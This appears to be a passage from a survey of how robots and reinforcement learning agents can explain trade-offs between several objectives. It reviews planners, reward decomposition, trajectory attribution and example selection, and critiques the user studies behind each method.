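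A linear program of this kind may return a plan that chooses some actions at random, like the coin toss in the previous section. Sukkerd and colleagues exclude such plans because the robot makes the journey only once and a fixed plan is easier to describe. They add a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state and allow at most one "yes" per state. The result is a *mixed-integer* linear program, which is generally much harder to solve.

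The designer also has to choose how large an improvement the program should look for. With a very small target, the program may return a route that is only two seconds faster and teaches the sender nothing, while a very large target may rule out every plan. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest a soft limit. The alternative must be at least as good as the robot's own plan on the objective in question, and if it misses the target, the program adds a penalty that grows with the shortfall. They leave the choice of target and penalty to later work.

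This choice affects how reasonable the robot appears. Suppose the robot chooses the first of the three routes from the previous section (9 minutes with 1 point of intrusiveness, 4 minutes with 4 points, 1 minute with 9 points). With a strict limit of 8 minutes, the program finds the 4-minute route, so the user learns that the robot chose not to save 5 minutes by adding 3 points of intrusiveness. With a strict limit of 2 minutes, she learns that it chose not to save 8 minutes by adding 8 points, which is easier to defend. Both accounts are true, and the robot's weights are the same in both.

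### What "not worth it" reveals about the weights

The program puts each comparison into a fixed sentence pattern. For the two-route map, it would produce roughly this: "I could shorten the trip by 0.586 and reduce expected collisions from 2 to 1 by going through locations 2 and 3 instead. However, this would be very intrusive at one location and somewhat intrusive at another. I decided not to do that because the shorter trip and fewer collisions are not worth the extra intrusion."

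The sender can see from the figures what the robot gave up and what it gained. The robot rejected the short route because its weighted total was worse, and "not worth" in the last sentence only restates this. A sender who disagrees learns that the robot's priorities differ from hers, but not who chose them or why.

Still, every rejected plan puts a limit on the robot's exchange rates. In one of Sukkerd and colleagues' examples, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. If nothing else differs, the robot must treat a collision as at least as bad as a delay of 12.5 minutes (5/0.4). If it also rejects a safer route that takes 8 minutes longer and has 0.2 fewer expected collisions, it must treat a collision as no worse than a delay of 40 minutes (8/0.2). The user can then work out that the rate is between 12.5 and 40 minutes per collision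 without seeing the weights, but she has to do the division herself because the explanation gives only the differences.

The wording can also mislead people about which plans other weights would select. If the earlier compromise of 6 minutes and 6 points replaces the 4-minute route, a search for a plan that takes at most 8 minutes finds the compromise, because the 1-minute route is more intrusive. The robot then explains that saving 3 minutes is not worth 5 more points, and the sender might conclude that a robot that gave more weight to time would have taken the compromise. Such a robot would take the 1-minute route, because the compromise is an unsupported plan, which no weights would select. The search does have the advantage of finding such compromises.

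### The experiment with package senders

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants judged whether the robot's plan was the best available at a given list of dollar prices, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

The experiment used 16 price lists with three maps each, making 48 questions. In half of them, the planner had used the participant's own prices, so the robot's plan was the best one for her. In the other half, it had used randomly drawn priorities that led to a worse plan for her.

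All participants saw the robot's route on the map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw explanations comparing the route with one to three alternatives. As a check, participants had to work out the total cost of the robot's plan, with a calculator if they liked, and answer one easy question. Seven people failed. The other 99 (49 without explanations and 50 with them) gave three answers each, or 297 in all.

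The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so this doesn't mean that participants were right 3.8 times as often, although the paper does describe them as "3.8 times more likely to be correct". The published regression gives the logarithm of the odds as

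0.75 + 1.34 (with explanations) − 1.01 (if the robot's priorities differed)

For a typical participant and a typical question, this corresponds to the following probabilities of a correct answer:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot shared the participant's priorities | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Robot had different priorities | 0.43 | 0.75 |

In the top row, the odds rise from about 2.1 to 8.1, but the probability rises by a factor of only 1.3. In the bottom row, the probability rises by a factor of 1.7. That is still a large improvement, and it is largest where the user most needs to notice a problem. At the two ends of the confidence interval, the bottom row's probability would rise from 0.43 to 0.61 or 0.85.

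Confidence rose by 0.42 points, from about 2.8 to 3.2, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.74. Without explanations, participants were wrong more often than right when the robot's priorities differed from theirs, yet they were just as confident as when the priorities matched. Sukkerd and colleagues combined correctness and confidence into a score from −4 (completely confident and wrong) to +4 (completely confident and right). When the priorities differed, the average score was about −0.2 without explanations and 1.5 with them.

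Garlan (2021) reports, in slides from a talk about the project titled *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, that people without explanations tended to agree with the robot. The probabilities in the table fit this. Without explanations, a typical participant would accept the robot's plan 68% of the time when it was the best and 57% of the time when it wasn't, so she could hardly tell the two cases apart. With explanations, the figures are 89% and 25%. Because the explanations always argue for the robot's plan, they might have persuaded people to accept even unsuitable plans, but participants who read them rejected most of the plans that were wrong for them.

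### What made the difference

The study doesn't show which part of the explanation helped, because only the group with explanations saw any alternatives. With a price list and two priced plans, those participants could add up both totals and see which was lower without reading the robot's reasons for its trade-offs. The other group had to find and price alternative routes on the map themselves. A third group that saw the alternatives and their figures, but not the robot's reasons, would have shown whether the reasons added anything.

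Even a participant who does all the arithmetic correctly can get the wrong answer, because the program may not show her the plan she would prefer. Suppose that her prices are $1.20 per minute and $1 per point of intrusiveness, and that the robot has chosen the 9-minute route from the last example:

| Route | Cost at her prices | Does the robot show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes, 1 point (robot's choice) | $11.80 | Yes |
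| 6 minutes, 6 points | $13.20 | Yes |
| 1 minute, 9 points | $10.20 | No |

She compares the first two plans, finds the robot's plan is the better of the two, and wrongly concludes that it is the best available. Cases like this may account for some of the errors participants made when given explanations.

The dollar prices are another limitation. Sukkerd and colleagues needed them to know which answers were right, but few senders could state a price for a collision or for disturbing an office. The experiment therefore tested whether people can check a plan against priorities someone has written down for them. It didn't test whether the explanations help people who are still unsure what they want, or office workers who might object to the trade-off. The participants were also unusually practised, since each had completed more than 50,000 tasks on the site and passed a test on applying price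 lists to plans.

### Conflicts that hold whatever the weights

Some facts about a trade-off don't depend on the weights. On the two-route map, the only route shorter than 3.5 units crosses a private room, so a robot can't take a trip that short and avoid private rooms, however heavily its designer weights privacy.

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested explanations based on facts of this kind in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*. The user has a list of properties she wants in a plan, and each plan either has a given property or lacks it. If she asks why a plan lacks one, the program lists the others she would have to give up to get it. It prepares these answers by searching for *minimal conflicts*, which are sets of properties that no plan can have all at once, although dropping any one of them makes the rest possible.

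In one of their three test tasks, a parent has to spend the afternoon driving the family to soccer training, a music lesson and other activities, and also shop, all within each place's opening times. If she asks why she can't shop before sports, the program may answer that her child would then miss the music lesson. In the other two tasks, trucks deliver packages on limited fuel, and a Mars rover collects data with limited energy and time.

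For each task, Eifler and colleagues analysed data from 40 people recruited online, half of whom could ask the program questions. Participants picked the properties they wanted, received a plan, and revised their choice as often as they liked. Since none of them had a real stake in the result, the researchers gave each property a fixed number of points and paid a bonus of £1.50 to £2.50 to anyone who reached 60% of the maximum. The planner and the explanations did not use the points.

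People who could ask questions tended to find better plans. The advantage was clearest in the parent's afternoon task. In the delivery task, it appeared after about 12 minutes. The advantage disappeared after about 21 minutes in the rover task, where both groups were at around 80% of the maximum score after half an hour. People who had used the tool in an earlier task did better in the rover task than newcomers and gained more from the explanations.

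How the researchers excluded participants may have inflated these differences. They excluded 11 of the 50 people who had the question feature because they never used it, but only 2 of the 36 people in the other group, who had no such feature to ignore. If people who ignore a tool also tend to put less effort into the task, these exclusions removed the weakest participants from the first group but not from the second. Participants who asked more questions scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was only about 0.3 in each task and could be due to chance (*p* between 0.15 and 0.2).

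The comments suggest that a list of conflicts is harder to understand than it looks. Three users were unsure whether choosing one property in a conflict ruled out one of the others or all of them. In a minimal conflict of three properties, a plan can satisfy any two but not all three. Among people without the question feature, seven wanted to know which properties conflicted, but thirteen wanted to know what the task allowed, such as whether they could leave a guitar at the music lesson.

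For the delivery robot, the designer would have to turn quantities into yes-or-no properties. If "arrive soon" became "arrive within five minutes", a route that takes five minutes and one second would fail. The answer also shows the sender only that she can't have both speed and privacy on this map. She still needs the weights, or something equivalent, to learn why the robot chose privacy.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) extends this line of work by using a large language model to let users ask in ordinary language about conflicts. Its user study again assigned each goal a value to stand in for participants' own preferences.

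### Alternatives that the user names

Sukkerd and colleagues' program chooses the alternatives itself, so a user who wonders about one corridor may get an explanation about another. Garlan describes a later, planned extension in which the user could ask "why not this way?" and the program would find a new plan with her route as a constraint. She could also ask why the robot didn't wait for someone to move an obstacle, and each answer could lead to a narrower question. *Interactive Explanation for Planning-Based Systems* presents early work on such questions.

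*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) presents a system for users who already have an alternative in mind. In the example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, expects the plan to include both small and big fire engines, and both a social media post and a statement to the press. The system's model includes two rules that the chief doesn't know. The two types of engine can't go out together, and a social media post makes a separate press statement impossible because the media will already have the story. The system searches for the smallest set of missing facts that rules out the chief's request. One fact is enough here, so it explains only the rule about the media.

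The system then treats the request as evidence of what the chief wants and can suggest a new plan in three ways. It can keep as much of the request as possible, show the conflicting actions and ask which to drop, or list the largest combinations that would work. On a workstation, the explanation took 51 seconds and each of the last two methods took about 30 seconds.

This approach requires the system to know what the user believes, and Valmeekam and colleagues assume it does from the start. It also deals mainly with whether a plan is possible. If the chief's alternative would work but cost more, the system reports the difference in cost and lets the chief go ahead or ask for more explanation. When that cost combines several objectives, the difference has the same weakness as the delivery robot's single total.

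Valmeekam and colleagues also asked whether people want to compare the system's plan with their own. In a simple delivery task, 35 students chose a plan and then saw the system recommend one that seemed impossible given what they knew. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 20 wanted to know why the system preferred its plan to all others, and 12 (38%) asked why it had not suggested theirs. The share of contrastive questions was much higher in Krarup and colleagues' study, at 89.9%, but there a question could count as contrastive without naming an alternative. Valmeekam and colleagues expect experts with something at stake to ask about their own plans more often.

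The students needed two missing facts to make sense of the recommendation. Of those who learned them one at a time, by asking about their own plan and then asking for more, 83% accepted the recommendation, compared with 42% of those who received both at once. The groups were small and the students had chosen their own type of explanation, so the gap may reflect differences between the students. Accepting a plan is also weaker evidence of understanding than the correct judgements that Sukkerd and colleagues measured.

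### How people explain the difference between two plans

When people explain the difference between two plans themselves, they usually give a cause. Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 people four planning tasks with the best plan for each (*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, 2026). They then added a constraint that made the plan slower or the task impossible, and asked participants to explain why. Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described the difference.

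In one task, a driver has to deliver meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer, and the meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. The trip takes longer with an unrefrigerated truck because the driver has to go to the butcher first, before the meat spoils. An explanation that mentions only the longer route describes the difference between the plans but leaves out this cause.

Krarup and colleagues tested whether a stated reason was a cause by removing the condition it named from the task, then comparing the best plans with and without the added constraint. If the plans were now equally good, the condition fully accounted for the difference. Participants' explanations contained 265 reasons of this kind. Removing the condition eliminated the difference for 60% of them and had no effect on it for 18%. In a satellite task, for example, several people blamed the time needed to switch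 on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while it was busy with something else.

By this standard, the sentences from Sukkerd and colleagues' program describe how the plans differ but don't explain what caused the robot's choice. A causal explanation of the detour would mention that location 2 is somebody's private room, since the robot, with equal weights on its objectives, would take the short route if the room were public. The person who sent the robot can check whether the room is private, and the person in the room learns that the robot took the detour because of her.

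However, the participants never had to explain a preference. In all four tasks, the better plan was the faster one, so the cause was always a fact about the task. When a robot gives up time for privacy, its weights are also part of the cause, and the same test can apply to them. The designer changes a weight until the two plans are equally good, which gives the threshold from the previous section. The threshold is therefore a causal explanation in this sense, and it replaces "not worth it" with a figure the sender can dispute.

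## Breaking a learned agent's decision down by objective

A planner can answer "why not the other route?" by using its map and weighted formula to solve the problem again under a new constraint. An agent trained by reinforcement learning often has neither. During training, the agent receives only the weighted sum of its rewards. It adjusts the *parameters* of a neural network, the numbers that determine the network's output, until its actions earn high sums. (Engineers also call these numbers weights, but "weight" here always means the number that multiplies an objective.) After training, the robot drives without using the reward formula.

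The designer therefore can't look inside the robot to find out how many seconds it will give up to stay out of an office. She also can't change that trade-off by editing a number, so she has to retrain the robot. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) warns that small changes in the weights can then lead to drastically different behaviour. Some agents avoid retraining by taking the weights as an extra input alongside their sensor readings. These *preference-conditioned* agents respond to new weights at once, but they aren't guaranteed to respond correctly.

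*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls an explanation of a learned agent *intrinsic* if it comes from a policy designed to be interpretable, and *post-hoc* if researchers produce it after training. *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rosero) counts reward decomposition as intrinsic because the designer has to build it into the agent.

### A separate value for each objective

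Many learned agents choose the action with the highest *Q-value*. The Q-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Like a plan's total, a single Q-value doesn't show what the agent gave up on one objective to gain on another.

In *reward decomposition*, the agent receives a separate weighted reward for each objective and learns a Q-value for each. It takes the action whose Q-values have the highest sum. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* that these separate values be used to explain why an agent prefers one action to another.

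Suppose the delivery robot learned its policy with a weight of 1 per second, 50 per expected collision and 2 per point of intrusiveness. At a junction it can go round by the corridor or straight through an office. Its estimates for the rest of the trip are negative because all three objectives are costs:

| | Round by the corridor | Through the office | Advantage of the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
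| Time | −40 | −25 | −15 |
| Collisions | −5 | −14 | +9 |
| Intrusiveness | −2 | −12 | +10 |
| Total | −47 | −51 | +4 |

The robot takes the corridor. The last column lists the reasons for and against this choice, which a user can view as a bar chart with one bar per objective.

With many objectives, the chart becomes hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention a video-game agent whose reward has more than ten components. They therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the shortest list of reasons that still justifies the choice. For the robot, the program works it out in three steps:

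1. It adds up the corridor's disadvantages. There is only one, time, so the sum is 15.
2. It collects advantages, largest first, until they outweigh that sum. Intrusiveness contributes 10, which is too little. Adding collisions brings the sum to 19, which is enough.
3. It checks why both advantages are necessary. Without the smaller one, only 10 would remain, and the program looks for the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than 10. Time alone does.

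In symbols, let Δ*c* be the advantage of the chosen action on objective *c*, and let *d* be the total size of the disadvantages. The list of advantages is the smallest set *M* for which

Σ Δ*c* > *d*, summed over the objectives in *M*

The robot could then explain: "I went round because that is less intrusive and makes a collision less likely. Together these outweigh the delay, but neither would on its own."

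In this example the list leaves nothing out. If the corridor avoided ten points of intrusiveness instead of five, its advantage on that objective would be 20, enough to outweigh the delay by itself. The explanation would then be shorter and include only privacy and time, so a safety officer who read it would not learn that the choice also affected collisions.

Each bar also includes the weight on its objective. The 9 points for collisions are 0.18 expected collisions multiplied by a weight of 50. A user who sees only the 9 can't tell whether the office is dangerous or the robot puts a large weight on collisions. To separate the two, the designer has to divide each bar by its weight and show that the corridor takes 15 seconds longer but avoids 0.18 expected collisions and five points of intrusiveness.

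She can also use those figures to estimate the collision weight at which the two actions tie. This happens when 0.18 times the weight equals 5, so the weight is about 28. For a learned agent this is only approximate, because the figures are estimated for a robot that keeps its present policy for the rest of the trip. A robot retrained with a weight of 28 might also drive differently after the junction.

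### Estimates that contradict each other

The bars make sense together only if they describe the same future. This depends on how the agent learns them. After each step, the program moves the estimate for an objective towards

*r*ᴄ + *γQ*ᴄ(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r*ᴄ is the reward just received for that objective, *s*′ is the new state, and *γ*, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The program has to assume some next action *a*′, and Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three choices.

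An earlier method, HRA, estimates the reward for each objective as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that objective alone. In a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster, this produced an agent that reached the cell directly below the treasure and then drove into a wall until time ran out. Its gold estimate was based on fetching some gold next, and its treasure estimate on taking the treasure. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode and any chance of more gold, so the agent stayed put, where its estimates always included both rewards.

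A method based on the SARSA algorithm bases its estimates on the action the agent actually takes next during training, including random actions it tries in order to learn. The estimates therefore describe an agent that sometimes makes mistakes by acting at random, although the finished agent no longer does so.

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead assume the agent takes the action with the best total across all objectives. They prove that each estimate then converges to the correct value, provided the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action in every state often enough. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. In the grid world, however, where they could calculate the true values, their network's estimates came very close, while HRA's stayed far off.

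They also trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, with a reward split into eight parts. Near the landing pad, the bars showed that the terms for speed and distance from the pad decided almost everything the agent did, although one would expect the crash penalty to matter most. Both terms are shaping rewards, which guide training. Decomposition can therefore show whether the finished agent is governed by terms that stand for real outcomes or by those that guide training, a question that Knox and colleagues' review left to the designers of driving rewards.

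These were case studies for engineers, and the method requires an agent built for it. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* later extended the method to *actor-critic* agents, in which one part picks actions and another estimates their value.

### Students and a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken a course on AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects on a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. It had learned separate values for six types of reward.

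One group saw only the game. A second also saw reward bars, and a third also saw *saliency maps*, images that highlight the parts of the map that most affect the agent's estimates. The fourth group saw both. At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's target. They then saw what it did and, in three of the groups, the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Each of four basic ideas counted for 25%, and the researchers added a little for further insights and deducted a little for errors.

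People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (*p* = 0.005). The two groups that saw bars, combined, also did better than the two that didn't (*p* = 0.012), while the corresponding difference for saliency maps was weaker (*p* = 0.086). But people who saw only the bars with the game did not do significantly better than those who saw the game alone.

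Prediction accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, no group improved over time, and no explanation was consistently best. At three decision points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. At another, everyone who had only reward bars was wrong, apparently because the choice depended on the agent's own health, which the saliency maps highlighted. The group with both explanations had 17 timeouts, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

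So the bars helped people describe the agent afterwards, which is roughly what the sender of a package needs. A supervisor needs to predict the robot, and the results are little reason to rely on the bars for that. Participants also never had to judge whether the agent's trade-offs were acceptable or what its exchange rates were. And 78% of them had played at least ten hours of strategy games, so they knew more about this agent's task than office workers know about robot navigation.

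Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent seemed "paranoid" about hurting its allies. Its estimates predicted large penalties for harming allies even when it attacked enemies. The agent had learned with a SARSA method, so the estimates still accounted for random attacks on allies that it no longer made. These participants had no training in AI, yet they found an error in the estimates that they could not have seen from the game alone.

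Later studies changed the task. The two studies in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) tested people's understanding of trade-offs more directly. Participants saw four situations per agent and judged which of two reward components the agent preferred. The studies compared reward decomposition, a display of what would have followed from another action, and a combination of the two. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes training several agents in one environment on different rewards and testing whether an explanation helps people identify each agent's goal.

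*GANterfactual-RL*, another 2023 paper, offers a rough comparison with reward decomposition. In a separate study, people who saw reward decomposition reached 60% of the maximum score for understanding an agent. Participants in *GANterfactual-RL* reached 50% after seeing images of the game, altered so that the agent would have acted differently. The tasks differed, so the ten-point gap may not be due to the methods. The altered images helped people understand the agents better but did not help them choose the right agent for a given job.

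### Removing a behaviour and retraining

Reward bars explain one action at a time. TREX, a method by Rajapakse and colleagues, finds longer patterns of movement and measures how each affects the balance between objectives. It is post-hoc, so it can work with an agent that has no separate value estimates for each objective.

They applied it to three simulated robots, each with two objectives and a preference-conditioned agent, the "expert". The procedure for each robot runs as follows:

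1. They set the expert's weights to (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25) in turn and record 25 runs at each setting, with a random action 5% of the time.
2. They cut the recordings into overlapping segments of 20 steps. A neural network turns each segment into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups similar segments.
3. They train a new agent to imitate all the recordings for one setting. This is the copy.
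4. They train further agents in the same way, each time leaving out one group of segments.
5. They compare the results of these agents with those of the copy, objective by objective.

If leaving out a group makes the robot faster but less energy-efficient, the segments in that group must have been saving energy and reducing speed. The table gives the results for a two-legged running robot with speed and energy weighted equally. Higher is better in every column except the attribution score, and the last column is the total, which under this weighting is the average of the speed and energy results.

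| Agent | Speed | Energy saving | Change in speed | Change in energy saving | Attribution score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1,781 | 2,129 | | | | 1,955 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 | +34% | −15% | 0.488 | 2,100 |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 | +24% | −6% | 0.297 | 2,105 |
| Without group 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 | −29% | +11% | 0.394 | 1,816 |

Leaving out group 0 had the largest effect. In the typical segments Rajapakse and colleagues examined from that group, the robot took small, slow hops, whereas groups 1 and 2 contained longer, faster strides. (Their discussion section states the effect of removing group 0 the wrong way round, but the table and the pictures are consistent.) A plain explanation would be that the robot saves energy by mixing small hops into its run, which an owner can picture more easily than a weight of 0.5.

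The *attribution score* is meant to be high when a group of segments helps one objective and harms the other. The preprint prints the formula as

|*w*₁Δ*R*¹ − *w*₂Δ*R*¹|

where Δ*R*¹ is the relative fall in the first objective's result. The same term appears twice, and the second one should presumably be Δ*R*². As printed, the score would be zero for every group at equal weights. The scores in the table above equal the difference between the two relative changes with no weights at all (0.340 + 0.148 = 0.488). For the other two robots, most published scores match the corrected formula with the weights included, so scores for different robots are not comparable.

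The results also varied a lot with the setting. At weights of (0.75, 0.25), leaving out any one of the running robot's six groups changed neither objective by more than 5%. The tables give one figure per agent and don't show how much it would vary if the researchers retrained the agent, so small differences mean little.

Training a new agent for every group takes a lot of computation. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) instead fits a simpler statistical model that predicts how well an agent would do if it learned from a given selection of recordings. The model's estimates of each recording's influence had a 50% higher rank correlation with the results of actual retraining than earlier shortcuts did. The model can also capture cases where two recordings matter only in combination, which leaving out one group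 at a time may miss.

TREX has not been tested on users. Rajapakse and colleagues inspected and described the segments themselves, so it is unknown whether an owner would see "small hops" in the same pictures.

### Trade-offs as directions in the network

A reader usually cannot learn anything about a neural network's objectives from its parameters. In *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Wang and Herrmann (2025) make some parameters interpretable by linking changes in them to movements along the Pareto front.

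They train a policy with one set of weights, then continue training it briefly with slightly different weights. If the first policy has parameters *θ* and the second has *θ*′, the difference *θ*′ − *θ* is a direction. New policies come from moving along it:

*θ* + *α*(*θ*′ − *θ*)

With *α* = 0.5 the new policy lies halfway between the two, and with *α* = 1.5 it lies beyond the second. Close to the starting point, the results on the objectives change roughly in proportion to *α*. If the second policy is a little faster than the first and uses a little more energy, a further step in the same direction should increase both speed and energy use. With three objectives, two such directions are enough to explore the nearby part of the front.

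Xia and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, measuring *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one of the learned policies can match or beat. For a hopping robot with two objectives, the method scored 487,000 with a million training steps, compared with 375,000 for the best of four rival methods. Its score was already 476,000 after the straight-line steps, before a final round of training.

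The link holds only near the starting policy, and the error grows with distance from it. In one example, the brief retraining made the policy jump to a different family of solutions. Two policies trained separately may also perform alike with very different parameters, so a direction found for one may not apply to the other. The experiments measured the quality of the policies, not whether anyone understood them better. An engineer can use a direction to see what she would gain and lose overall by adjusting the policy, but it doesn't explain why the robot made a particular move.

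### Whether the explanation matches the agent

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produces the agent's behaviour. Reward bars do well on this test when the agent chooses by adding up the values they show, but those values may still be poor predictions. If the office in the earlier example were really no more dangerous than the corridor, the corridor would lose its advantage on collisions and the office would be the better choice by 5 points. The bars would still show the detour as the better choice, and the user couldn't tell from them that the collision estimate was wrong. The designer can check the estimate by running the robot many times and comparing actual collisions with predicted ones. In actor-critic agents, the bars may also misdescribe how the action was chosen, because one part of the agent estimates the values and another picks the action.

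Preference-conditioned agents raise a different doubt, because they may not do what their weights imply. Rajapakse and colleagues' figures for a swimming robot, whose objectives are speed and energy saving, show this:

| Weights given to the expert | Speed | Energy saving | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 129.9 | 140.6 | 135.3 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 233.0 | 73.4 | 153.2 |

If the weights apply to the results as printed, the agent with equal weights would have scored 13% higher by behaving as it did under the other setting. Instead, it gave up 103 units of speed for 67 units of energy saving, although a unit of each counts the same under equal weights. An owner who read exchange rates from the weights would misjudge this robot even if her arithmetic was correct.

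Zhang and colleagues study this shortfall mathematically by measuring how much the best policies for different weights differ in the situations they lead to and the actions they take. In their setting, the more these policies differ, the greater a learning agent's worst-case total loss compared with always acting optimally for the weights it receives. Preference-conditioned agents may therefore be least reliable where the objectives conflict most, which is also where people most need the trade-off explained.

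TREX adds a risk because it explains a copy of the expert, and its findings about which movements matter to the copy may not apply to the expert. For the swimming robot at weights of (0.25, 0.75), the copy scored 69.8 for speed and the expert scored 51.3. That gap of 18.5 is nearly as large as the biggest effect of leaving out any group of segments, which was 19.5. The running robot's copy was also not the best agent for its weights, since leaving out group 0 or group 1 raised its total by more than 7%. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that training the copy may shift its behaviour and suggest refining that step.

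Even accurate values for every objective can leave out something people care about. Mone and colleagues give the example of a submarine that trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it. Two policies may score almost the same on both objectives, and so look nearly equivalent when compared by objective, while one always goes left and the other always goes right, perhaps into another country's waters. To find such cases, the researchers record 50 runs of each policy, use a neural network to summarise the movements, and flag pairs of policies that score alike but move differently. A person then has to decide whether the difference matters.

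### Language models with several rewards

Developers of language models face a related problem when they train a model on human feedback with competing criteria, such as helpfulness, safety and honesty. If they combine the criteria into one weighted reward, the weights affect the model's parameters, but a user can't infer them from an answer. Zhang and colleagues instead train a small set of policies and, for each set of weights, use the one with the highest expected weighted total. They report gains similar to those in their robot experiments. A developer could at least tell users which policy produced an answer and which weights selected it, much as a planner can list its routes with the range of weights that selects each one. This would not show how the chosen policy weighed helpfulness against honesty in a particular sentence. To show that, the model would need something like a separate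 value estimate for each criterion, and those estimates could be wrong in the same ways as a robot's.

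## Telling people the weights or showing them the behaviour

A robot's owner can tell people the weights on its objectives, or show them its behaviour and let them infer its priorities. The weights are exact, but people have to work out what behaviour follows from them. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that this is hard, particularly when a reward has many *features* (the paper's word for objectives) or features that are hard to define. It cites earlier evidence that people understand a robot's policy better when they see examples of its behaviour along with the numbers.

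What a viewer learns from an example of a robot's behaviour depends on what she expected it to do. In the paper's example, a robot takes two extra steps to go round a patch of mud. A viewer who expected it to drive straight through can infer that mud counts against a route. If she had thought the mud was impassable, she would have learned nothing about the robot's priorities.

### Choosing examples that reveal a trade-off

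Many of a robot's trips reveal little about its weights. A car alone on a motorway stays in its lane at the speed limit whether its designer put safety or speed first. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) therefore have the robot choose which situations to show. They imagine a short training phase in which passengers learn what to expect.

To choose well, the robot needs a model of how a viewer learns. Huang and colleagues assume that she already knows which objectives matter and has many possible sets of weights in mind. Each example changes how likely she finds each set, *θ*:

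P(*θ* | examples) ∝ P(*θ*) × P(example 1 | *θ*) × … × P(example *n* | *θ*)

The program adds one example at a time, always the one that most increases the probability of the robot's true weights. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example helps.

Suppose the sender thinks the delivery robot will drive up to 1, 2, 3 or 4 extra units to avoid a private room, with each figure equally likely. The right figure is 3. She can't rule out any of them by watching a trip that passes no rooms. If she sees the robot drive 2.5 extra units to avoid a room, she can rule out 1 and 2, so the probability she gives to 3 rises from a quarter to a half. If she then sees it cross a room to save 3.5 units, she can rule out 4 as well.

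A viewer with perfect judgement would need only one example of the car's driving. Each set of weights produces a slightly different path, so she could rule out every set but one. People can't see such small differences. Huang and colleagues therefore also modelled viewers who keep a set of weights in mind as long as it would have produced a path similar to the one they saw. They tried three measures of similarity:

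- **Reward:** the two paths have nearly the same total under the weights in question.
- **Position:** the car is in nearly the same places at the same times.
- **Strategy:** the car makes the same kind of manoeuvre, such as merging behind another car.

In some versions the viewer discards a set of weights once the difference passes a limit, and in others she considers it less likely as the difference grows. Huang and colleagues chose these settings so that several examples would be useful, rather than basing them on measurements of how people learn.

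### What people learned from the examples

The experiments used a simulated car on a three-lane road with one other car. The program could choose from 21,216 situations, most of which involve no conflict between the two cars. The rest fall into three types, each with two possible strategies. For instance, a car that has to merge can speed up and merge ahead of the other car or slow down and merge behind it.

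Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online, and 161 passed an attention check. Each person watched the examples chosen under one model of the viewer, then picked which of four paths best matched the car's style in each of six new situations. The score for each answer was the person's confidence from 1 to 7, made negative if the answer was wrong.

The model that compares positions and discards weights at a fixed limit gave the best results, beating the model of a viewer with perfect judgement (*p* = 0.025). However, its advantage over eight randomly drawn situations, which a separate group of 28 people saw, could be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). The number of examples made no difference (*r* = 0.03).

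The chosen examples did not cover all of the car's strategies. People who had seen the car merge ahead but never behind tended to think it would always merge ahead, and they did worse on a merge-behind question than people who had seen neither kind of merge. Huang and colleagues then required the examples to include every strategy and tested this on 53 more people. Examples that met the requirement and also followed the best model did better than the random situations (*p* = 0.049), but random examples that met it did not (*p* = 0.159).

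This is weak evidence for choosing examples by a model of the viewer. The 0.049 would not remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the groups were recruited in separate rounds. The evidence that one-sided examples do harm is stronger. Scores correlated strongly (*r* = 0.83) with the number of helpful examples when one-sided ones were counted as negative, although Huang and colleagues devised this measure after seeing the pattern. An owner who shows office workers only the robot's detours may leave them worse at predicting when it will cross a room than if she had shown them nothing.

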